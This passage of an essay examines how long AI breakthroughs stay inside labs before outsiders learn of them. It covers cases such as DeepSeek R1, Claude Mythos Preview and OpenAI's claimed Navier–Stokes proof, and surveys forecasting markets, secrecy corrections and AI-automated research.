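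DeepSeek has not said when it knew that the methods worked. V3's main training run took less than two months, so the lag for the finished model was probably short. Within a few days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on an arithmetic game, for about $30. They did not match R1, but they showed that people outside DeepSeek could make its published method work.

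### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, also in San Francisco, was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally by 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card, its published report on tests and risks. Outsiders learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune found a draft announcement among unpublished files that Anthropic had left open to the public by mistake. Anthropic confirmed it was testing a new model with a few customers. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, at least six weeks after internal use began, and gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

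Anthropic restricted access to the model because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it wanted the selected users to fix their products before attackers had similar tools. Most of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could not publish them, and outsiders had to take the total largely on trust. For some flaws, it published digital fingerprints of its reports so that it could later prove it had already written them.

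In its first report on Mythos Preview, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. By the end of April, the institute had found that OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 could do it in two of ten, so Anthropic's lead on this test was weeks or less. OpenAI was almost certainly developing the same abilities while Mythos was still secret, because nobody can develop a frontier model in three weeks.

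A company can also keep using a restricted model for its own research. In late July, Anthropic reported that it had used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods and had spent $100,000 on tokens, as Willison (2026) noted on his technology blog. Few outsiders could have tried this with the same model.

### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The model's result was that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Two of the four versions of the official problem allow such a force.

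OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually precise dates for events inside the company. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. One group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes result on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If this account is right, the lag before outsiders learned of the result was three days.

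OpenAI first announced its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that outsiders had nothing to check at that point. They had reason to be careful, because in October 2025 OpenAI staff had said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. This time OpenAI soon posted the proof and the Lean code.

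Outsiders could see that AI was improving at mathematics, even though they could not have known about a model 11 days into training. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra. By September, Anthropic and Google had also reported progress, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI turned its attention to outside forces after hearing about their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it can't rule out that anonymised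 data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. Outsiders can't settle this because they can't inspect the training data.

### How far outsiders have checked the mathematics

Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct, but that the 166-page paper had taught them very little (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Their confidence rests mainly on Lean. Once Lean accepts a proof, people only have to confirm that the statement at the top of the code correctly expresses the problem.

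However, Lean accepting the code does not show that the written proof in the paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave Astra a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a false proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code even though the written proof was still wrong.

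Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one place the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore well supported, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

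On 21 September OpenAI said that the model had solved more than 100 other open problems, without saying which. The company published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. These figures don't give the model's success rate, because OpenAI released only results that it considered significant and a group can contain several of them.

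The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it also revised 14 others. The low proportion withdrawn may partly reflect how few of the manuscripts anyone could have read in a day. By late November about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to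 solve.

OpenAI was more secretive about a third announcement. On 26 October it said that the model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code, but not the written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this weak form of existence doesn't count towards the official problem unless the solver also proves further properties. If he is right, OpenAI's description of the result is misleading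 even if the code is correct.

The model itself is the hardest part for outsiders to check. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every manuscript from a single prompt, but it has not released the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. A correct theorem is good evidence that the system can do mathematics, but it doesn't show how many attempts the system needed or how much help it had.

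A rival seems to have matched the model within 11 weeks. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. OpenAI's manuscripts in October had claimed only a weaker, related result. On 21 November two organisations that support Lean certified the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that no outsider had yet reported confirming the statement, but the named certificate is better evidence.

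Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed that day that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, a harder result than OpenAI's. Nobody outside their team had checked the proof when Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate the proof depends on.

### The lags side by side

The table lists results separately if OpenAI disclosed them at different times. "Matched" means that another group had something comparable, which is a matter of judgement in every row.

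| Breakthrough | Known inside | Disclosed | Recognised | Disclosure lag | Matched by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Spring 2017; exact date unknown | 12 June 2017 | By some specialists at once; by the public after November 2022 | Weeks to a few months | OpenAI built on it within a year |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | Unknown; early results by November 2023 | Leak, 22 November 2023; release, 12 September 2024 | September 2024 | More than 9 months to release | 10 weeks after release |
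| DeepSeek V3 | Unknown | 26 December 2024 | By specialists at once; by markets on 27 January 2025 | Unknown, probably weeks | American models were already comparable |
| DeepSeek R1 | Unknown; an earlier version worked by November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | Unknown | Same day, by Kimi k1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 24 February 2026 | Leak, 26 March; announcement, 7 April 2026 | April 2026 | At least 6 weeks to announcement | About 3 weeks, on one set of tests |
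| Navier–Stokes proof | 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | September 2026; prize undecided | 3 days, by OpenAI's account | Related claim on 20 November, not yet checked outside |
| The 722 manuscripts | Over 100 problems solved by 21 September 2026; other dates unknown | 6 October 2026 | Checking continues | At least 15 days for some | Unknown |
| Yang–Mills existence proof | Unknown | Claim, 26 October; code, 10 November 2026; written proof withheld | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |

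Outsiders may learn of a result soon after it is achieved without understanding it, as with the Transformer, or without being able to examine the system behind it, as with OpenAI's mathematics model. OpenAI hid its reasoning work longer than any other laboratory in the table hid a result, but people who followed the leaks and job moves had more warning of it than of the Navier–Stokes proof.

Five chosen cases can't give a general rate. All five are famous and eventually became public, and two are from the same company. A method that a laboratory has used since 2023 without disclosing it would have a longer lag than any in the table, but it isn't there because outsiders don't know about it. The cases also can't show that lags are getting shorter. A laboratory can easily announce a proof within days because the proof reveals little about how to build the model that found it.

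### Multiple discovery

If several laboratories would have made the same breakthrough within months of each other, it matters less which of them made it first. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when people independently discover the same thing. The best-known examples are calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Robert Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) argued that this is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. Merton also thought that many discoveries with one discoverer would have had more if other researchers had not stopped work when the first result was published.

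The obvious difficulty is that a list of multiples doesn't show how common they are. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that the number of teams reaching an idea independently follows a Poisson distribution, which describes rare and unconnected events. The share of ideas that exactly *k* teams reach is then

e^(−μ) μ^k / k!,

where μ is the average number of teams per idea. Merton's ratio of triples to doubles, 51 to 179, gives a μ of about 0.85. At that value, nobody would find 43% of the ideas, one team would find 36%, and two or more would find 21%. Only about a third of the discoveries that people actually made would be multiples. Merton could reply that this leaves out the teams that were close and gave up. His view and Simonton's are hard to separate with historical records, because researchers seldom document what they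 would have discovered next month.

DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 look at first like a clear case of simultaneous independent discovery. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, and Moonshot, in Beijing, announced them on the same day, 20 January 2025. Both companies trained a language model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and both reported that they needed neither tree search nor a separate model to judge each step. R1 scored 79.8% on the olympiad qualifying exam and Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%. Copying is unlikely because the details differed. For example, the companies used different formulas to update their models, and Kimi k1.5 could also reason about images.

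The two companies worked independently of each other, but both knew from OpenAI's o1 that reinforcement learning could produce long and useful reasoning, and both could read the same papers. The exact date is weak evidence of parallel work, because Chinese companies had a reason to publish before the Lunar New Year holiday at the end of January. Stronger evidence is that both had shown earlier reasoning models in November 2024, four days apart. That same week, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle published a method that also rewarded checkable answers, though for a less ambitious model.

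The case therefore supports a weaker claim than Merton's, that once people know something is possible, several good teams can find a way to do it within months. It doesn't show that anyone else would have built o1 in 2024 if OpenAI had not. The Navier–Stokes case is similar, because OpenAI's effort began with a rumour that others had succeeded. The rumour was partly wrong, but it persuaded the company to commit thousands of agents to the problem.

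DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Moonshot AI in Beijing both made the discovery, but DeepSeek got much more of the credit. Its R1 became famous around the world while Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 remained little known outside the field, partly because DeepSeek released its model's weights and Moonshot did not. A history based on fame would therefore miss Moonshot's breakthrough.

### Which innovations made training cheaper

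Another way to judge a breakthrough is to measure how much computing power it saves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. It attributed nearly two years of that progress to the Transformer alone.

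Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace gains in training efficiency to particular innovations. The usual estimates imply that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another tenfold, bringing the total explained to less than 100-fold.

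Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the amount of compute. Suppose two designs perform equally well in a small training run, but in larger runs the older one needs C^1.1 units of compute to match what the newer one does with C. The newer design then reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.1, which is about 2 when C is a thousand, 4 when it is a million and 8 when it is a billion. With these illustrative numbers, an idea that looks minor in a university laboratory can be decisive in a large data centre.

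Including such effects, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,900 times. At the scale of the largest models of 2025, they attributed 91% of the total to the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. DeepMind researchers in London published the work on that balance in 2022 as the Chinchilla study. They showed that a 70-billion-parameter model could outperform their own 280-billion-parameter model for the same training compute, because it had learned from far more text. Part of that gain came from correcting a mistake, since developers had been following OpenAI's earlier advice to put most of their extra compute into larger models.

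By this measure, two groups that now belong to the same company made most of the progress, and both published it. But the measure favours published ideas, because researchers can't remove an innovation from a model if they have never heard of it. Any trick that a frontier laboratory has kept secret would be part of the unexplained gain. The measure also covers only the efficiency of training a model to predict text, up to 2023, so it excludes the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1.

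## Forecasting where the next breakthrough will come from

Most specialists who read the Transformer paper in 2017 took it for a translation method, so predicting where a breakthrough will come from should be even harder than recognizing one after it is published. People who publish forecasts usually predict something simpler, either which company will build AGI first or which will have the best model at the end of the month. Only the monthly forecasts have much of a track record.

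### Who will build AGI first

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has an open question titled *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). In 2025 the question's 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026 there were 78 forecasters. Alphabet had barely moved, at 33.1%, but Anthropic had risen to 26.4% and passed OpenAI, at 21.6%. Anthropic led Arena's public ranking for most of the first half of 2026, so forecasters were probably reacting to its latest models. The question closes at the end of 2075, and it may be decades before anyone can score these forecasts.

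In November 2025, the play-money prediction market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI and Microsoft a combined 29% chance, Google 24% and Anthropic 12%. If nobody has built human-level AGI by 2030, the market will pay out on whoever has made the most progress towards it. Some users may therefore be betting on who will lead in 2029 rather than on who will build it first.

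Neither group expects much from outside the companies. Traders on the play-money market gave governments a 9% chance, and universities, independent researchers and non-profit organisations a combined 0.7%. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus saw an 87% chance that the first AGI would come from a for-profit corporation. In December 2024, those answering Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* put the chance of a nationalised developer at 12%. But all these questions are about a finished system, so a company that built it would be counted as the developer even if the crucial idea came from a university.

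### Betting on the best model

Polymarket and Kalshi run monthly markets where people bet real money on which company has the best AI model. If a contract that pays $1 when Google wins costs 70 cents, bettors are giving Google about a 70% chance. Both sites settle these markets by Arena's ranking of text models. They use the ranking without "style control", which corrects for features such as length and formatting, so a company can gain from longer or better-looking answers.

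DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the winners since August 2025. The site promotes betting companies, but it takes the results from the markets' own data. The table also includes two earlier forecasts from The Deep View's *Prediction markets* and one from a Taiwanese news report, 吳 (2026), *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

| Polymarket question | Date of forecast | Favourite | Winner |
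|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the end of March 2026 | December 2025 | Google, 74% | Anthropic |
| Best model at the end of June 2026 | December 2025 | Google, 65% | Anthropic |
| Best model at the end of October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Google, 70% | Google |
| Best model at the end of November 2026 | 24 November 2026 | Google, 97% | Still open on 24 November |

The two misses are weak evidence that the bettors were overconfident, because both had the same cause. Claude Opus 4.6 took first place in February and kept it for months.

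The list of winners is more useful for judging how far ahead anyone can forecast. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won October. Predicting that the previous month's winner would win again would have been right 12 times out of 14. Predicting that the current winner would also win six months later would have been right twice in nine attempts. The lead changed only twice in this period, so these rates could look quite different after another year. But companies can overturn a small lead quickly. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between them from 7 October to 18 November 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

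Even a good forecast of this kind has little to do with breakthroughs. On 13 October, a week after OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts, Polymarket's bettors gave the company less than a 1% chance of having the best model that month. They had good reason to ignore the manuscripts, because visitors to Arena can't vote for a model that OpenAI has not released.

Which lab leads also depends on the ranking. In November, while Google led Arena, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports.

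Traders in Kalshi's monthly market bet on a particular model, which is harder to forecast than a company. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi listed won. Anthropic won on Polymarket in two of those months, presumably with a Claude model that Kalshi had not listed. If people can't list next month's candidates when there are only a few serious companies, they will be much worse at listing candidate ideas.

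Another Kalshi contract is on which company will lead LiveBench's coding test on 31 December 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that bettors gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance in August. A panel of eight people the article calls experts gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 36.7%, and companies not on Kalshi's list 9.5%. One unlisted company, the American firm Abacus.AI, was already in fifth place with an adapted version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 that scored higher than the original. If it had won, the winner would have been based in the United States, but most of the research behind its model would have been done in China.

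Insiders could make these markets more accurate. An employee who knows that a strong model is about to come out could bet on it, and a sudden rise in the price would tip off outsiders before the announcement. But Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes companies trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. The markets on AI models may also be getting less accurate as betting declines. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) argues that more bettors make a market more accurate, and betting on Polymarket's monthly contract fell from $36 million in December 2025 to $4 million in October 2026.

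### Will China take the lead?

In 2025 the *State of AI Report*, a yearly survey written by investors, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard within a year. Its essay *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* required the result to cover broad ability and said that "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." In July 2026 Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's ranking for web development. The report admitted that this was a lead on one task but still graded the prediction a hit, which contradicts the standard set in the essay.

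State of AI Report grades its own predictions. It counts 31 of its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 as hits, eight as partial hits and 20 as misses. Predictions about research did better (63%) than those about geopolitics (38%). The predictions came without probabilities, so it's hard to say whether this is a good record. Someone who gets half of their predictions right may be an excellent forecaster if they make only bold ones.

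Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and a simple forecast would assume that this gap continues. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop evasion of export controls and the copying of American models. A 24-month lead would be far longer than any Epoch AI has recorded. Anthropic is also advocating for the policies that it says would produce this lead, and it would benefit from weaker Chinese competition.

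Foreign-policy specialists disagree about whether any small group of countries or companies will keep the lead. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses to a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran between April and June 2026. Respondents moved a slider between two futures for 2035, one in which two or three actors could build frontier models and one in which dozens could. Forty-six per cent leaned towards concentration and 54% towards wide diffusion. Only 10% chose a position near the middle.

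Older respondents produced the majority for diffusion. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64. Without the oldest group, 57% of respondents expected concentration. The younger respondents may use the technology more, or they may put more weight on the last few years. Only 17% of respondents who gave their profession were AI researchers, so the survey is better evidence of what policymakers are hearing than of what will happen.

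### Forecasts for the new laboratories

In October 2026 FutureSearch estimated when several new companies might have their own frontier model. It gave Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, a 10% chance by June 2028, a 25% chance by September 2029 and a 50% chance by October 2031. For David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, the median estimate was 2036. FutureSearch expected Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop to need many years, if it ever succeeded, partly because the company wants to automate research rather than build a general chatbot. In FutureSearch's pessimistic scenarios, several companies never develop a frontier model.

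These forecasts start from how far behind the newcomers are. Thinking Machines Lab's best models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five scored between 54 and 58. Safe Superintelligence had released no models or papers, and a launch expected in August never happened. Computing capacity is another obstacle. FutureSearch's median estimate is that Discovery Loop will have about 0.21 gigawatts in 2028, and OpenAI had nine times as much at the end of 2025.

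Nobody can check the forecasts yet, and FutureSearch appears to produce them with an automated research service. FutureSearch also counts a takeover as a failure. It sees about a 25% chance that a larger company will absorb Reflection AI's team, which would end its independent route to a frontier model. If the team then had an important idea at its new employer, a forecast of "never" would still count as correct. That outcome would matter to an investor, but someone looking for the source of the next breakthrough should follow the researchers.

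### CSET's early-warning prototype

A forecaster can also look for early signs of an advance instead of trying to predict it years ahead. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that CSET built to look for such signs in China. The prototype is called a "watchboard", after the lists of warning signs that intelligence analysts check regularly.

The team started with about 30 Chinese organisations working on mainstream AI, brain-inspired AI or links between brains and computers. They built a database of the organisations and their scientists, with their locations, joint papers and citations. Then they drew up lists of warning signs and between 100 and 200 search terms, in Chinese and English, including the names of selected scientists. Prototype software searches for these terms in the database, in a large collection of scholarly papers, and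 in news and web pages. It alerts an analyst to any matches but produces no probabilities, and the analyst decides whether the matches matter.

Hannas and colleagues give one success and one failure. The success was Xiamen University, which Baum had dropped from his 2017 survey of AGI projects after its best-known programme ended. In 2021, the team found a revived AI institute there, with 93 papers written jointly with the internet company Tencent and a professor who called the problem of forgetting old skills the key to AGI. They didn't find an active AGI programme, but thought the university was moving back towards one.

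The team missed the build-up in Wuhan, where a large computing centre opened in 2021 and a state research institute used it for a general AI model that could handle text, images and sound. They had already seen some of the evidence in 2020, when they found a $10.2 million grant to a scientist at a Wuhan university, nearly 90 times the average for such projects. They left it out of their totals as an outlier. Excluding outliers is normal in statistics because one huge value can distort an average, but an early-warning system is meant to detect them.

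Neither case is a proper test, because the team chose both after the event. Neither Xiamen nor Wuhan has since become home to a leading developer. The team's starting list looks better in hindsight because it included Alibaba, which in June 2021 had announced that it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model. An English-language survey had found no sign of such a project there a year earlier. DeepSeek didn't exist in 2022, so no list could have included it then. But the watchboard might well have found DeepSeek's papers in 2024 and alerted analysts to them a year before the stock market reacted. It can help outsiders recognise work sooner, but only once that work has been published.

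### Correcting the record for secrecy

If laboratories disclose different shares of their work, counting their known breakthroughs will favour the more open ones. Suppose laboratories A and B each make 50 breakthroughs, but A discloses 80% of its breakthroughs and B discloses 20%. Outsiders will know of 40 from A and 10 from B, and will conclude that A makes 80% of all breakthroughs.

If outsiders knew the disclosure rates, they could correct the count:

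breakthroughs made ≈ breakthroughs disclosed / share disclosed.

For A this gives 40 / 0.8 = 50, and for B it gives 10 / 0.2 = 50. But nobody outside B knows its rate. If it could be anything from 10% to 40%, B may have made between 25 and 100 breakthroughs, and A's share of the total could be between 33% and 67%. The same record is therefore consistent with B being anywhere from half to twice as productive as A.

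Uncertainty about the open group matters less. If A's rate could also be anything from 70% to 90%, the range for its share widens only slightly, to between 31% and 70%. Outsiders would therefore learn most from better information about the most secretive laboratories. If a laboratory discloses nothing, the formula fails, because zero divided by any rate is zero.

The correction also assumes that a laboratory withholds breakthroughs at random. It is likely to withhold the most valuable ones and publish the rest, so forecasters could misjudge which group matters more even with an accurate count. And if A and B both make the same breakthrough, as often happens when several good teams work on a problem, adding their totals will count it twice.

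### Inferring a breakthrough from silence

Outsiders can ask a similar question about one laboratory that has announced nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 30% chance of holding a breakthrough. If it doesn't have one, it stays silent 95% of the time and otherwise announces something that turns out to be less than it seemed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent laboratory has a breakthrough is

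0.3 × *h* / (0.3 × *h* + 0.7 × 0.95),

where *h* is the chance that it would hide a breakthrough if it had one.

| Chance that it would hide a breakthrough | Chance that it has one, given its silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 95% | 30% |
| 100% | 31% |

If a laboratory usually announces its successes, its silence is good evidence that it has none. Outsiders learn less from the silence of a more secretive laboratory. Even if they were certain that it would hide a breakthrough, its silence would raise the chance that it had made one by only one percentage point, because a laboratory with nothing to report would probably be silent too. Safe Superintelligence's lack of papers is therefore very weak evidence about its research.

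Georgy Flyorov's inference in 1942 was stronger because physicists had been publishing eagerly on nuclear fission and then stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was a 30% chance of secret work, and that the chance of all the leading physicists falling silent was 90% if there was secret work and 5% if there wasn't. Their silence would raise the chance of secret work to 89%.

Flyorov had found no German papers on fission in two years either, according to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), and concluded that both sides must be working on a bomb. Some of the silence was deliberate. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts that physicists first tried to restrict publication in the spring of 1939 because they feared what the Nazis might do with the results.

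Flerov was right about Britain and the United States. Germany also had a secret project, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, Soviet scientists later found that it had not got very far. He could infer from the missing papers that people were working in secret, but not how well the work was going. Likewise, an AI laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a subject might have made a breakthrough or might only be hoping to make one.

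Accounts differ on what his letter achieved. Linda Hall Library says that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme, while the museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet intelligence also learned of the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* says that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a ploy to make the Soviet Union waste money. The missing papers were useful evidence against a ploy, because an enemy can feed false reports to a spy much more easily than it can persuade its best physicists to stop publishing.

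### What predicts the source?

Compute and money are the obvious things to watch for forecasters who want to look further ahead, since every recent frontier model has needed a lot of both. The best support for watching them is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, because a laboratory with few chips might overlook such an idea.

Compute is less useful for predicting which company will lead among those that have plenty of it. In March 2026, Stanford HAI put xAI second on Arena with 1,495 points, one ahead of Google, although Epoch AI's estimate of xAI's compute was well under half of its estimate for Google DeepMind. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than any of the American leaders but was 79 points behind Anthropic. By the Elo formula, voters would have preferred DeepSeek's answers to Anthropic's about 39% of the time. Arena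 is an undemanding test, but ranking the companies by their chips would have given the wrong order.

Other forecasters would track where researchers go. Noam Brown's move to OpenAI in 2023 gave outsiders a better hint of its reasoning models than any satellite image could. Anthropic's eight monthly wins on Polymarket also came after a year in which it hired far more researchers and engineers than it lost. But talented people join companies that are already doing well, so hiring may follow success as much as cause it. A famous founder doesn't guarantee frontier models either. Mira Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, but her new company's first models were far behind the frontier.

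Laboratories that publish can use each other's improvements, as DeepSeek could with GRPO, so a group of them should advance faster than the same laboratories working in secret. But rivals that don't publish can read the papers too, and the American companies that stopped publishing have so far kept their lead. Openness may help an idea develop but have little effect on which laboratory has the next one. This is hard to study because outsiders can count only the ideas that come from open laboratories.

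The last view is that the next breakthrough will come from outsiders with a different method. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two gaming chips and easily beat the established methods of recognising images, when many specialists had little time for neural networks. Forecasters still find such winners hard to name. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* gave OpenAI 29%, Google 17% and "another organization" 28%, and another organization won. (That only means it wasn't one of the six companies on the list, so it need not have been small.)

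Betting on outsiders is risky because most of them, like the Human Brain Project, never reach the frontier, and people forget about them. Successful outsiders also tend not to stay outside. Google bought the Toronto researchers' company within months, and one of the three, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI. So the next important idea may well come from an outsider and become famous through a system built by a large company.

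Compute seems the best of the four for ruling out candidates, at least for a new system. Job moves are more useful for guessing what a company will try next. Neither helps much with an idea that needs only a few chips and comes from someone who isn't well known yet.

### AI systems that do AI research

Compute could become a better guide to where breakthroughs will happen if AI systems learn to do AI research. A company could then use its chips to run AI researchers, and the company with the most chips would have the most researchers. If it also had the best internal model, its researchers would be better than anyone else's, and they would get better still as they improved the model.

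The companies' own figures suggest that this has begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which can carry out a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

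These figures call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. Writing code is also only part of research, and more code doesn't always produce more results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

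In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found a gap between agents' engineering and their judgement. Given the questions behind two unpublished papers, the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. The sample was tiny, and newer models have come out since. Experts may also expect too little of AI. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI-driven research, and it thinks recent test results show that the median expert underestimated progress by a wide margin.

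Whether automation concentrates discovery depends on how much adding AI researchers speeds up research. Suppose, for illustration, that speed grows with the square root of the number of AI researchers, because many of them repeat each other's work or wait for the same experiments. A company running four times as many as its rival would then advance twice as fast. If speed grew only with the fourth root, it would advance about 40% faster. The companies' figures can't settle this because they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes.

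Where the next breakthrough happens also depends on who can use the best models. If a company sells its best model, a university or small start-up can rent the same automated researcher, which would spread discovery more widely. A company that keeps the model to itself has a head start until it lifts the restriction. The clearest example so far is OpenAI's mathematics model. No university could have rented the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, because OpenAI had not released the model.

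That case also suggests that discovery may concentrate in a few companies before it concentrates in one. Anthropic's internal model seems to have matched OpenAI's within three months, and the lead on Arena passed from Anthropic to Google in October, a few weeks after Anthropic reported its 26%. If automated research were already giving one company a growing advantage, we'd expect the leader to widen its lead. Arena is a poor test of this, though, because a company can keep its best model off it. The advantage would appear first inside the laboratory, perhaps months before any public ranking changed.

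### Which questions people can forecast

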